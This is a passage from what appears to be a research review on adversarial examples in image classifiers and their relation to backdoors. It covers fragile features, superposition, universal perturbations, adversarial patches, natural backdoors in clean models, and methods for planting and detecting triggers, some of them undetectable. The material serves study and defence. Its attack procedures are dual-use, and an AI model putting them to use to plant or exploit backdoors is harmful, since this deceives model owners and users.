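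Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a curved version, the dimpled manifold model. In this model, training first brings the boundary close to the sheet, then bends it slightly around the training pictures so that each lies just barely on the correct side. An attacker again needs only a short step away from the sheet.

Some evidence supports the geometric picture. Earlier work had found that the gradients of robust networks line up with the main ways in which the data vary. Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023) forced this alignment directly in *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* and found that it made networks more robust to gradient-based attacks. Their test would be more convincing if it included attacks that don't use gradients, which would help rule out gradient masking.

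Nakkiran gives a clear example of overfitting making a network vulnerable to small perturbations. His pictures are entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from pixel noise of at most 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule could resist any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. He trained a standard network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Fitting the wrong labels had forced the decision boundary to pass very close to the pictures.

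If overfitting were the general cause of adversarial examples, better regularisation (any technique that discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data) should make them disappear. It would also be surprising that adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks trained from different random starts have no obvious reason to tilt their decision boundaries the same way. The most direct evidence against this explanation is an experiment in which a network learned to recognise ordinary pictures from adversarial perturbations.

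### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a perturbation can work by adding genuine evidence for the wrong class. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker does as much harm as the budget allows:

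E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature is predictive but fragile if it helps identify the correct class but stops doing so under a small perturbation. The weighted sum in the 10,000-input model is an example, because the inputs lean only 0.02 towards the correct class and a change of 0.03 reverses that lean.

Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that people can't see. (In poisoned data, a trigger is a pattern of this kind that somebody has planted.) If natural pictures contain many faint predictive patterns, an accurate network will rely on some of them, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation. Adversarial examples then transfer to other networks, because networks trained on similar pictures tend to find the same patterns.

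To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the fragile patterns pointed to the right answer:

1. They trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. For every training picture they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one on the list.
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD towards that target, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A change of this length is equivalent to shifting every pixel value by about 2.3/255.
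4. They gave the perturbed picture the target class as its new label. To a person it looked like the original picture with a wrong label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

They repeated the procedure with a perturbation budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet classes into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

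| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. In the version in the last row, every picture of a cat has the label "deer", so a network that learned to recognise cats as people do would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The network was right 43.7% of the time, which was possible only if it learned from the perturbations. They must therefore have exploited more than accidents of the first network, or the second network would have learned nothing about real pictures from them.

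A companion experiment removed fragile patterns instead of isolating them. Ilyas and colleagues recorded an adversarially trained network's last-layer activations for each training picture. They then altered a different, randomly chosen picture until it produced the same activations, and gave it the first picture's label. The new training set should contain mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 21.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training on the original pictures. When they built the set with an ordinary network instead, robust accuracy was again zero. Training data can therefore affect how vulnerable a network is, even when the training method stays the same.

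The gain was far below the 70.9% of the adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and found an even larger gap, with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network and 2.0% for the one trained on the altered pictures. The altered pictures probably still contained fragile features, because most of the successful attacks on the network trained on them appeared to exploit such features.

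### Replies and replications

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two respondents, Goh and Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but each independently got the relabelling experiment to work. Crawford and colleagues later reached 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. But the size of the effect varies with the attack. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, the new network assigned 23.7% of ordinary test pictures to their true class and 40.4% to the next class on the list, so it learned more from what the pictures visibly showed than from the perturbations.

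In a reply titled *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. With random labels, a visible feature such as overall colour starts out unrelated to the new label, but pushing a picture towards "frog" may make it very slightly greener, and a network could learn from that small correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier only on features that he could prove to be robust, and it reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set. Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from robust features rather than fragile ones. With the fixed rule, his classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so the fixed-rule version of the experiment is better evidence.

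Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left out the perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, had it label all 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8", and a network trained on those labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. He concluded that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which the first network's mistakes pass on what it had learned to the new one.

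Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that the second network can have a different architecture, so it can't be copying weights. It must be learning features from the first network, as they had hypothesized. This answer is fairly good because, with the fixed rule, unperturbed pictures would have taught the wrong class every time, so the perturbations must have carried the information. But Wallace shows that a network can learn a good deal from wrong labels without any fragile features, so success in such an experiment doesn't prove that such features exist.

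Nakkiran's objection went further, because he constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He used the network under attack and ten others trained on the same task. At each step he changed the picture to lower the first network's loss on the wrong class and the other ten networks' average loss on the correct class. The resulting pictures fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. He then relabelled these pictures by the fixed rule and trained a new network on them. It classified 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class on the list, so it had learned what the pictures looked like and nothing from the perturbations.

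Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing flaws in networks won't remove those. They also said that the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer to other networks supported their account. In the original paper, they had trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, and the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those pictures. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this pattern because they don't transfer and networks learn nothing from them.

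At the usual budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD almost always alters something that other networks also use, so it rarely produces adversarial examples of Nakkiran's kind. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a network from different random starts and measured how much a perturbation changed their combined output, scaled so that 1 is the usual difference between real pictures of the two classes. They treat a score near zero as the sign of a "bug", a flaw specific to the network under attack. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful targeted attacks scored below 0.10 at a budget of 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. These figures can't confirm that bugs fail to transfer, because the measure defines them that way, but independent evidence points in the same direction. Random flips, crops and similar changes restored the original answer for 85.7% of perturbations built by Nakkiran's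 method, but for only 4.5% of ordinary PGD ones.

The definition of a fragile feature remains a weak point. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that gives the same values on all real pictures. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) similarly combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one to make a feature that satisfies the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but say that such mixtures can't explain their result. They argue that, with the fixed rule, the attack would reverse only the useless part, and the useful part would then teach the wrong class.

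People can perceive the fragile patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. Their accuracy was well above chance for most of the images.

### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues describe what a network uses, but not how the network stores it. A later explanation concerns storage. Many researchers think of a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of activations: the more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations move in that direction. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more features than that, some of the directions must overlap. This is superposition. To read feature j, the next layer measures how far the activations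 point along its direction vⱼ, and it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and the product vᵢ · vⱼ is zero for directions at right angles. The sum is the interference from other features.

On ordinary inputs the interference is small, because few features are present at once. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.05. If three of them are fully present, they add at most 0.15 to the reading of feature j. An attacker can instead make all 100 present at a strength of 0.2 each, which adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if feature j itself were fully present. As in the linear explanation, many weak contributions add up, but here they come from the overlap between stored features.

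Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely present, so they controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks constructed from the known weights. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average overlap was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

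Gorton and Lewis have less direct evidence from a real image classifier, because its true features are unknown. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately than those of an ordinary one, which they interpret as less superposition. PGD pictures also activated an average of 351 dictionary entries in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for clean pictures. But they couldn't change superposition in the classifier to test whether robustness changed too. Even in the toy networks, vulnerability dropped temporarily when features arranged themselves in opposite pairs, so it depends on more than the amount of overlap.

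The arrangement is the subject of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. They can therefore recompute the true answer after an attack, and they count only attacks that leave it unchanged. Their network is linear and has fewer internal dimensions than classes. If W is the matrix that carries inputs to the internal layer, and w_y and w_c are the directions from which the network reads the true and the target class, the best ℓ2 perturbation satisfies

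δ ∝ Wᵀ (w_c − w_y)

The perturbation is the ℓ2 gradient step for the difference between the two scores. It changes each input according to how much that input's direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, so inputs for apparently unrelated classes change too. PGD found nearly the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when they gave the network as many dimensions as classes.

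That last result depends partly on the task. With enough dimensions, the network can compute the correct rule exactly, and a classifier that is always right has no adversarial examples by definition. However, no one has an exact rule for classifying photographs.

The most specific account of transfer comes from the same toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how inputs for different classes occurred together and compared networks trained from different random starts. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all classes, the networks had almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Correlations in the data determine the arrangement, and networks with the same arrangement have the same weak directions.

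They then turned to vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and narrowed the last layer before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between classes to predict its effect on every class other than the original and the target, then compared the prediction with the actual effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions but only 0.16 with 10, as many as there are classes. The narrowest network was also a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3%. Attacks still succeeded at 10 dimensions, so overlap between classes in the last layer can't be the main reason they worked there, although overlaps in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

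Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with fragile features. He used the toy network of Gorton and Lewis but made 30 features strong, multiplying them by 6, and 70 weak, multiplying them by 0.2. After adversarial training, the network stored exactly the 30 strong features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. After ordinary training, it stored all 100 at the two highest levels. He infers that adversarial training makes a network give up fragile features, leaving fewer to pack into the same space. However, his settings almost guarantee this result. The attacks in his training had a length of roughly 1, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase or reverse several at once. Real features probably don't fall into two such distinct groups.

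### Comparing the explanations

The explanations lead to different expectations about transfer, adversarial training and the prospects for better models.

| Explanation | Transfer between models | Effect of adversarial training | Would a better-trained model be free of the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes add up | Expected if the models' weights mostly agree in sign | The network relies less on many weak inputs | A linear model often can't be; a deep network could be |
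| High-dimensional geometry | No reason to expect it | Limited gains at best | No, for the distributions the theorems cover |
| Boundary close to the data | Not expected if overfitting is the cause | Moves the boundary away, perhaps at no cost in accuracy | Yes, if training prevents overfitting |
| Predictive but fragile features | Expected, because models learn the same patterns | The network gives up useful patterns and loses some accuracy | No, if "better" means more accurate on the same data |
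| Superposition | Expected if the features have the same arrangement | The network stores fewer features or overlaps them less | Only with more room or fewer features |

The evidence on transfer favours the fragile-feature and superposition accounts. Nakkiran showed that an attacker can make examples that don't transfer, but this took a special method and ten extra networks. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made for an ordinary digit classifier fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made for the adversarially trained classifier fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. This fits the fragile-feature account if a perturbation has to alter features that both networks use in order to fool the adversarially trained one.

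Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, it fell from 95.3% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10. The fragile-features and superposition explanations both predict such a drop. The tilted-boundary explanation does not, since in the two-point example changing k from 20 to 0 increases the distance to the boundary twentyfold without reducing accuracy. However, the drop doesn't settle which explanation is right, because part of it may come from too little training data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that in one theoretical model, a robust classifier needs far more training data than one that is merely accurate.

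Crawford and colleagues tested more directly whether there is one cause or several. They estimated the smallest perturbation that changes the features a network shares with its copies. On CIFAR-10, its average ℓ2 length was 0.38 for ordinary networks and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. They then tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss. With perturbations limited to 3/255, the share of attacks that looked like bugs fell from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the perturbation needed to change shared features stayed at 0.38. A training method can thus remove many of the flaws peculiar to one network without making its fragile features more robust. Better training of this kind would help against very small perturbations but do little when the limit is 8/255.

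Most of the explanations are compatible. In each of them, an attack works by adding up many small effects. Fragile features would explain where the weak evidence in the linear argument comes from, and superposition is one way a network might store it. Overfitting can also bring the boundary close to the data, as Nakkiran's black and white pictures show, so the same network may both rely on fragile features and overfit. The geometric theorems may set an upper limit on robustness for some data, but ordinary classifiers fall well short of the robustness that adversarial training has already achieved.

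The fragile-features and superposition explanations differ on where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a pattern is fragile because it is faint in the pictures. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one that doesn't. The companion experiment with robust training pictures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because removing features from the data also leaves the network with fewer to store. A better test would use a network with room for every feature. If it were still just as vulnerable, the fragility would have to come from the data. So far, researchers have been able to run this test only in toy networks, where they know the complete list of features.

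## How a planted trigger differs from a universal perturbation

If networks rely on fragile patterns that recur across many pictures, one fixed change might fool a network on most pictures. Such changes exist. They are called universal perturbations, and they act much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody has tampered with the network.

### One perturbation for most pictures

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for a single change v that meets two conditions:

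‖v‖ ≤ ε

Pr[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ r

The probability is over natural pictures x, and r is the fooling rate that the attacker wants. Their algorithm builds v out of the smallest changes that work on individual pictures:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training pictures.
2. Take the next picture x. If v already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that carries x + v across the decision boundary, and add it to v.
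4. If v now exceeds the budget, project it back.
5. Keep going through the set until v fools the network on the required share of the pictures.

The changes for different pictures did not cancel one another out. With 10,000 training pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the algorithm found perturbations that fooled six ImageNet networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of new pictures. With only 500 training pictures, one for every two classes, the perturbation fooled GoogLeNet more than 30% of the time. A perturbation's direction matters far more than its length. On one network, a universal perturbation about 4% as long as the average picture changed 85% of the answers, while random vectors of the same length changed 10%.

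In a linear model with two classes, the gradient of the score is the same at every picture, so the same step lowers every score. A deep network's gradient varies from picture to picture, which makes universal perturbations more surprising. To explain them, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the direction of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer at each of many pictures, and found that these directions overlapped heavily. A random vector built from the 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of pictures not used to find those directions. Much of the overlap also carries over between networks. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled the other five networks tested on 53.6% to 73.5% of pictures.

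These fooling rates count any change of label, so they are not attack success rates. The algorithm has no target class, although most pictures ended up with one of a few "dominant" labels. A single network also has many universal perturbations. By taking the pictures in different orders, the algorithm found five for GoogLeNet that were almost perpendicular to one another. This may be why retraining helped so little. After five more passes through training data that included such perturbations, a new one still fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7%.

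### Adversarial patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on faint changes and replaced part of the picture completely. Their patch p maximises

E[ log Pr( c | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

where A pastes p into picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. E averages over random pictures, locations and transformations, and c is the target class. Gradient steps adjust the pixels of the patch, with no limit on how far each one may move.

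Brown and colleagues optimised one patch against five ImageNet networks together, with "toaster" as the target, and printed it as a sticker. One of the networks classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. Brown and colleagues suggest that a network trained to give one label per picture learns to detect the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. The patch had to be considerably larger to fool a network that they had not used to make it, and it fooled a commercial phone app only when it filled a large part of the view.

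### Who chooses the pattern, and what it costs

Gao and colleagues call the universal patch a "ghost" backdoor because it exists in a clean model but acts much like a planted backdoor. With a planted trigger, they say, the attacker can choose the pattern and usually succeeds more often, especially when aiming for a particular class.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted backdoors by altering the code that computes the training loss, without seeing the data or the finished model. Their triggers on ImageNet worked more than 99% of the time. They nevertheless regard an ordinary pixel-pattern backdoor as the weaker attack, since its author must first change the model to get what a universal patch achieves on an unmodified one. Their comparison, slightly simplified, is as follows:

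| | Universal perturbation or patch | Backdoor from poisoned data | Backdoor from altered training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs access to | The model's answers | The training data | The training code |
| Does the attack change the model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the attacker alter the input later? | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Is the pattern both universal and small? | No | Yes | Yes |
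| Can it make the model do a different task? | No | No | Yes |

Most of these contrasts are matters of degree. An attacker doesn't have to alter the input if the trigger occurs naturally, such as a certain name in a film review, but a clean model may also react wrongly to a naturally occurring feature. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that adversarial perturbations have also made a model perform a different task, although the perturbation covered almost 90% of the image.

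The difference in size between planted triggers and universal perturbations looked clearer in 2020 than it does now. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a single-pixel trigger in an ImageNet model, whereas a later toaster patch, in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), covered 5% of the image (2,880 of 57,600 pixels). But a toaster patch has to work at any position, while many planted triggers always appear in the same corner. When researchers looked for fixed-position patches in clean models, they found much smaller ones.

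### Natural backdoors

In the most thorough search, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) took 20 published kinds of planted backdoor and tested whether clean models already respond to triggers of the same kind. By their definition, a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and one fixed transformation sends most inputs of the victim classes to the target class without changing what a person would say the inputs show. The definition doesn't mention tampering, so it can apply to clean models. A person may notice the transformation, so it can alter an input much more than the usual definition of an adversarial example allows.

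A program can't consult a person at every step, so Tao and colleagues replaced human judgement with a measured distance. For a patch, the distance is the number of changed pixels. For a colour filter, it is the change in the activations of a separate network. They then searched by gradient for a transformation g that minimises

L(g(x), c, θ) + λ · k · (distance / β)ᵇ

averaged over a few hundred pictures for most kinds of trigger. The exponent b is greater than 1, so the penalty rises steeply once the distance passes the limit β. They counted a natural backdoor only if it was no larger than the planted backdoor of the same kind.

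One study examined 56 ordinarily trained models downloaded from the internet (40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code) and found 315 natural backdoors, meaning triggers that work although nobody planted them. Every model had at least one. The best of three existing scanners, which look for patches, found 65. In one ImageNet network, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, sent 93.82% of the validation pictures to the target class. The common 3 × 3 trigger covers the same share of a CIFAR-10 picture, and the planted patch used for comparison in the study had five times the area of the natural one. In each of the 14 language models, inserting ten words or fewer changed the answer more than 80% of the time.

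The results for 20 CIFAR-10 models vary widely with the kind of transformation:

| Kind of trigger | Average success rate in clean models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed place | 88.3% | 75.9%, 95.5% |
| Pattern computed for each picture | 57.7% | 37.5%, 82.1% |
| Faint blend with a second image | 86.4% | 61.3%, 99.9% |
| Slight warp | 31.5% | 18.9%, 46.4% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5%, 94.4% |
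| Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.86%, 100% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the triggers work. They are the best results among five or six target classes, and they include test pictures that already belonged to the target class, so a trigger that does nothing would score 10%. Replacing half of a picture with half of an aeroplane is also a dubious attack, since a person might no longer know which label is right. The results for patches and blends are still hard to dismiss, but the warp is an exception. Nguyen and Tran's planted warp worked on 99.55% of pictures, and most of that effect must have come from the planting, whereas a blended image can reach similar rates in some clean models.

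Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They built triggers that worked on three networks at once, then tested them on networks with different architectures trained on the same data. Most triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time, although one that altered colours and textures succeeded only about half the time on three of the networks. Changing the batch size, learning rate and other training settings reduced success at most moderately. These results fit the fragile-features account, in which the triggers use patterns that any network would learn from the data.

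Adversarial training should then help, because it makes a network rely less on such patterns. Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ResNet-50 models for ImageNet, each with a different ℓ2 budget. For the smaller budgets, patches within the size limit still succeeded more than 70% of the time. At a budget of 5, the search found only patches above the limit, but clean accuracy had dropped from 75.80% to 56.13%.

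Triggers that change colour and texture gave less consistent results. Their success rate fell to 20% at a budget of 1, with a clean accuracy of 70.43%, but the same search method reached 60% on the model with a budget of 3. The 20% may be the result of a poor search. Even if both figures are accurate, they are consistent with the training, which protects against small changes in pixel values. A filter that shifts the colours of the whole picture can far exceed the pixel budget while staying within the separate limit on activations. Robustness to small pixel changes is therefore weak evidence that a model has no natural backdoors.

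### Is a trigger just another feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of the training data.

Their argument starts from the fact that statistical methods for finding corrupted data rely on knowing what clean data look like, for example that the values roughly follow a normal distribution. No one has a comparable description of natural photographs. This is true, but it rules out less than it seems to, because a defender rarely starts with nothing. Turner and colleagues, for instance, used a small trusted set to find some of the wrongly labelled pictures.

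Khaddaj and colleagues claim that a trigger can look like a natural part of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. A dataset in which many cats wear hats is odd but possible, so a detector that removed those pictures might also remove legitimate ones. The experiment supports the claim for clean-label poisoning with an ordinary object. It is weak evidence about an identical white square on pictures of frogs and lorries all labelled "bird", because hardly any legitimate process would produce that pattern.

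The argument also depends on the converse, that natural features can act as triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues added a tennis ball to ImageNet pictures, which were then classified as "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer". The tennis ball is a weak example because the altered picture does contain one and the dataset allows only one label. Antlers on a horse are a better example because the animal is still a horse. The strongest evidence is the natural backdoors reported by Tao and colleagues and the experiment in which a network learned to recognise real pictures from adversarial perturbations alone.

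What follows is that every method for detecting poisoned data needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose one: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average score that a model gives to the training label of examples with a certain feature, when k other examples with that feature were in its training set. (The score is the margin by which that label beats the others.) The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

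s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful attack makes g low when there are no poisoned examples and high when all p are present, so g must rise steeply at some number k of poisoned examples in between. The proposed method measures the strength at only one k, which depends on how much of the data each model sees, and g may not rise steeply there.

That difference mattered in one of their eight CIFAR-10 experiments. They estimated strengths from 100,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data. With 5% of the examples poisoned, half of the poisoned examples were enough to teach the trigger fully, so further examples added nothing and the measured strength was about zero. Ranking by estimated strength placed a poisoned example above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on 30% of the data instead raised this to 99.34%. The figure was at least 97% in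 the other seven experiments. The assumption is therefore reasonable for ordinary attacks, provided the defender trains the models on a suitable fraction of the data.

Khaddaj and colleagues also defend on principle the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This holds if the only concern is what could go wrong, but an owner who wants to know whether a supplier has cheated has good reason to look for the planted trigger, however weak it is.

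### Attacks that combine both

Some attackers use adversarial perturbations to plant a trigger, as Turner and colleagues did in their clean-label method. Khaddaj and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10, with and without the perturbations:

| Share of examples poisoned | Perturbed before adding the trigger? | Accuracy on triggered test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 41.89% |
| 5% | No | 71.68% |
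| 10% | No | 52.08% |

Lower accuracy means a more successful attack. If the triggers were otherwise the same, adding the perturbations helped the attack more than doubling the amount of poison did. The result is still a plain backdoor, because the perturbations appear only in the training data and the attacker later presents only the trigger.

Joint attacks mix the two more thoroughly. Pang and colleagues, who described adversarial inputs and poisoned models as "evil twins", optimised the input and the model together; Tao and colleagues note that this attack also uses a patch-like trigger. A linear model shows why the combination is attractive. Let w be the honest weights for the target class, u the attacker's change to them and t the pattern added to the picture. The pattern then raises the target score by

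(w + u) · t = w · t + u · t

The first term is the effect the pattern would have without tampering, and the second is the effect of tampering. Suppose the attacker needs a rise of 2. An arbitrary sticker might give w · t = 0.1, so tampering must supply the other 1.9. If the attacker reshapes the sticker to follow the original weights and reaches w · t = 1.2, tampering must supply only 0.8, which can mean a smaller and less noticeable change to the model. A universal perturbation is the case u = 0. In a deep network the two effects don't simply add up, but the attacker can still rely more on one and less on the other.

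More recently, Cerreta and Costa (2026) claimed in *Everyone's a little bit racist* that a backdoor needs no planting. Using only a deployed classifier's answers, they searched for a fixed mask that makes it perform a second task. With one mask, a handwritten-digit classifier told the letters A and B apart with 96.45% accuracy, with the answer "4" read as A and "8" as B. They also turned a commercial filter for indecent images into a face classifier. It was about 86% accurate at telling two ethnic groups apart and about 65% accurate on age and gender, where guessing would give 50%.

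The masks exploit what the models already compute. A handwritten A looks like a 4 and a B like an 8, so part of the first result may not depend on the mask. In 12 runs on ethnicity, the search always matched the same group to the "indecent" answer, which suggests that the filter already treated the groups differently. Cerreta and Costa say that they activate a latent backdoor, and they distinguish their attack from adversarial reprogramming, an older technique that adds one perturbation to every input so that a model performs another task. The differences they draw are in how the attacker finds the mask and which property of the model it exploits. The mask is better described as a form of reprogramming than as a backdoor, because neither attack changes the model and the answer still depends on the picture, whereas a trigger forces one answer.

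### A definition based on the model's history

No definition based only on how a model responds to inputs can separate these cases, because a natural backdoor and a planted one may respond identically. The separation has to come from how the model was made. Wang and Zhao's third condition, that the trigger should rarely work on an untampered model, goes in this direction but sets a fixed limit, so a joint attack that draws on existing weaknesses could fail the condition even if it involved a good deal of tampering. A graded version avoids this. For a trigger T and a target class c, let

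planted effect = success rate of T on the model − average success rate of T on honest models

The honest models are those that the same task would have produced with honest data, honest code and honestly drawn random numbers. A model has a backdoor to the extent that someone deliberately gave some trigger a planted effect. The planted effect is zero for universal perturbations, natural backdoors and the masks of Cerreta and Costa, apart from chance differences between training runs. It accounts for nearly all of an arbitrary trigger's success rate and part of a joint attack's. The effect of the hats also counts as planted, because the network would not have linked hats with cats so strongly without the pasted pictures.

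A user with a single downloaded model can't apply this definition. The closest substitute is to test a suspicious pattern on other models trained independently for the same task. If the pattern also works on them, it is probably natural, as the transfer results of Tao and colleagues suggest. This test fails if all the models were trained on the same poisoned public dataset. A pattern that works on only one model may be planted, or it may exploit a flaw specific to that model, like the adversarial examples that Nakkiran built not to transfer.

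The user also needs a pattern to test. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a simple type of network while following the prescribed algorithm on the client's own data and rigging only the random numbers. Adding one secret vector to any input then reverses the network's answer. The vector has the form of a universal perturbation, but it is a backdoor by the definition above because it would have no special effect on an honest network. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the rigged network from an honest one, even with access to all the weights and training data.

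## Whether adversarial perturbations in a backdoored model use the backdoor

An attacker or defender can run PGD on a backdoored model without knowing about the trigger. The resulting perturbations may use the shortcut that the poisoning created, or the fragile patterns that ordinary classifiers also rely on. If they usually used the backdoor, a defender could run an ordinary adversarial attack and identify the target class from the model's mistakes.

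Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, found that adversarial perturbations in a backdoored model do use the backdoor. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with untargeted perturbations and counted how often the models predicted each wrong class. On a clean model, 10,000 adversarial examples were spread almost evenly over the classes, but on backdoored models more than 40% were classified as the backdoor's target class, compared with the 11% expected from an even spread over nine wrong classes. The most common class changed whenever they planted the backdoor with a different target, so it wasn't simply a class that attracts adversarial examples in any model. The pattern also appeared when the backdoor mapped each class to the next one on the list instead of using a single target. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against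 Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, reported the same pattern for other combinations of trigger and dataset.

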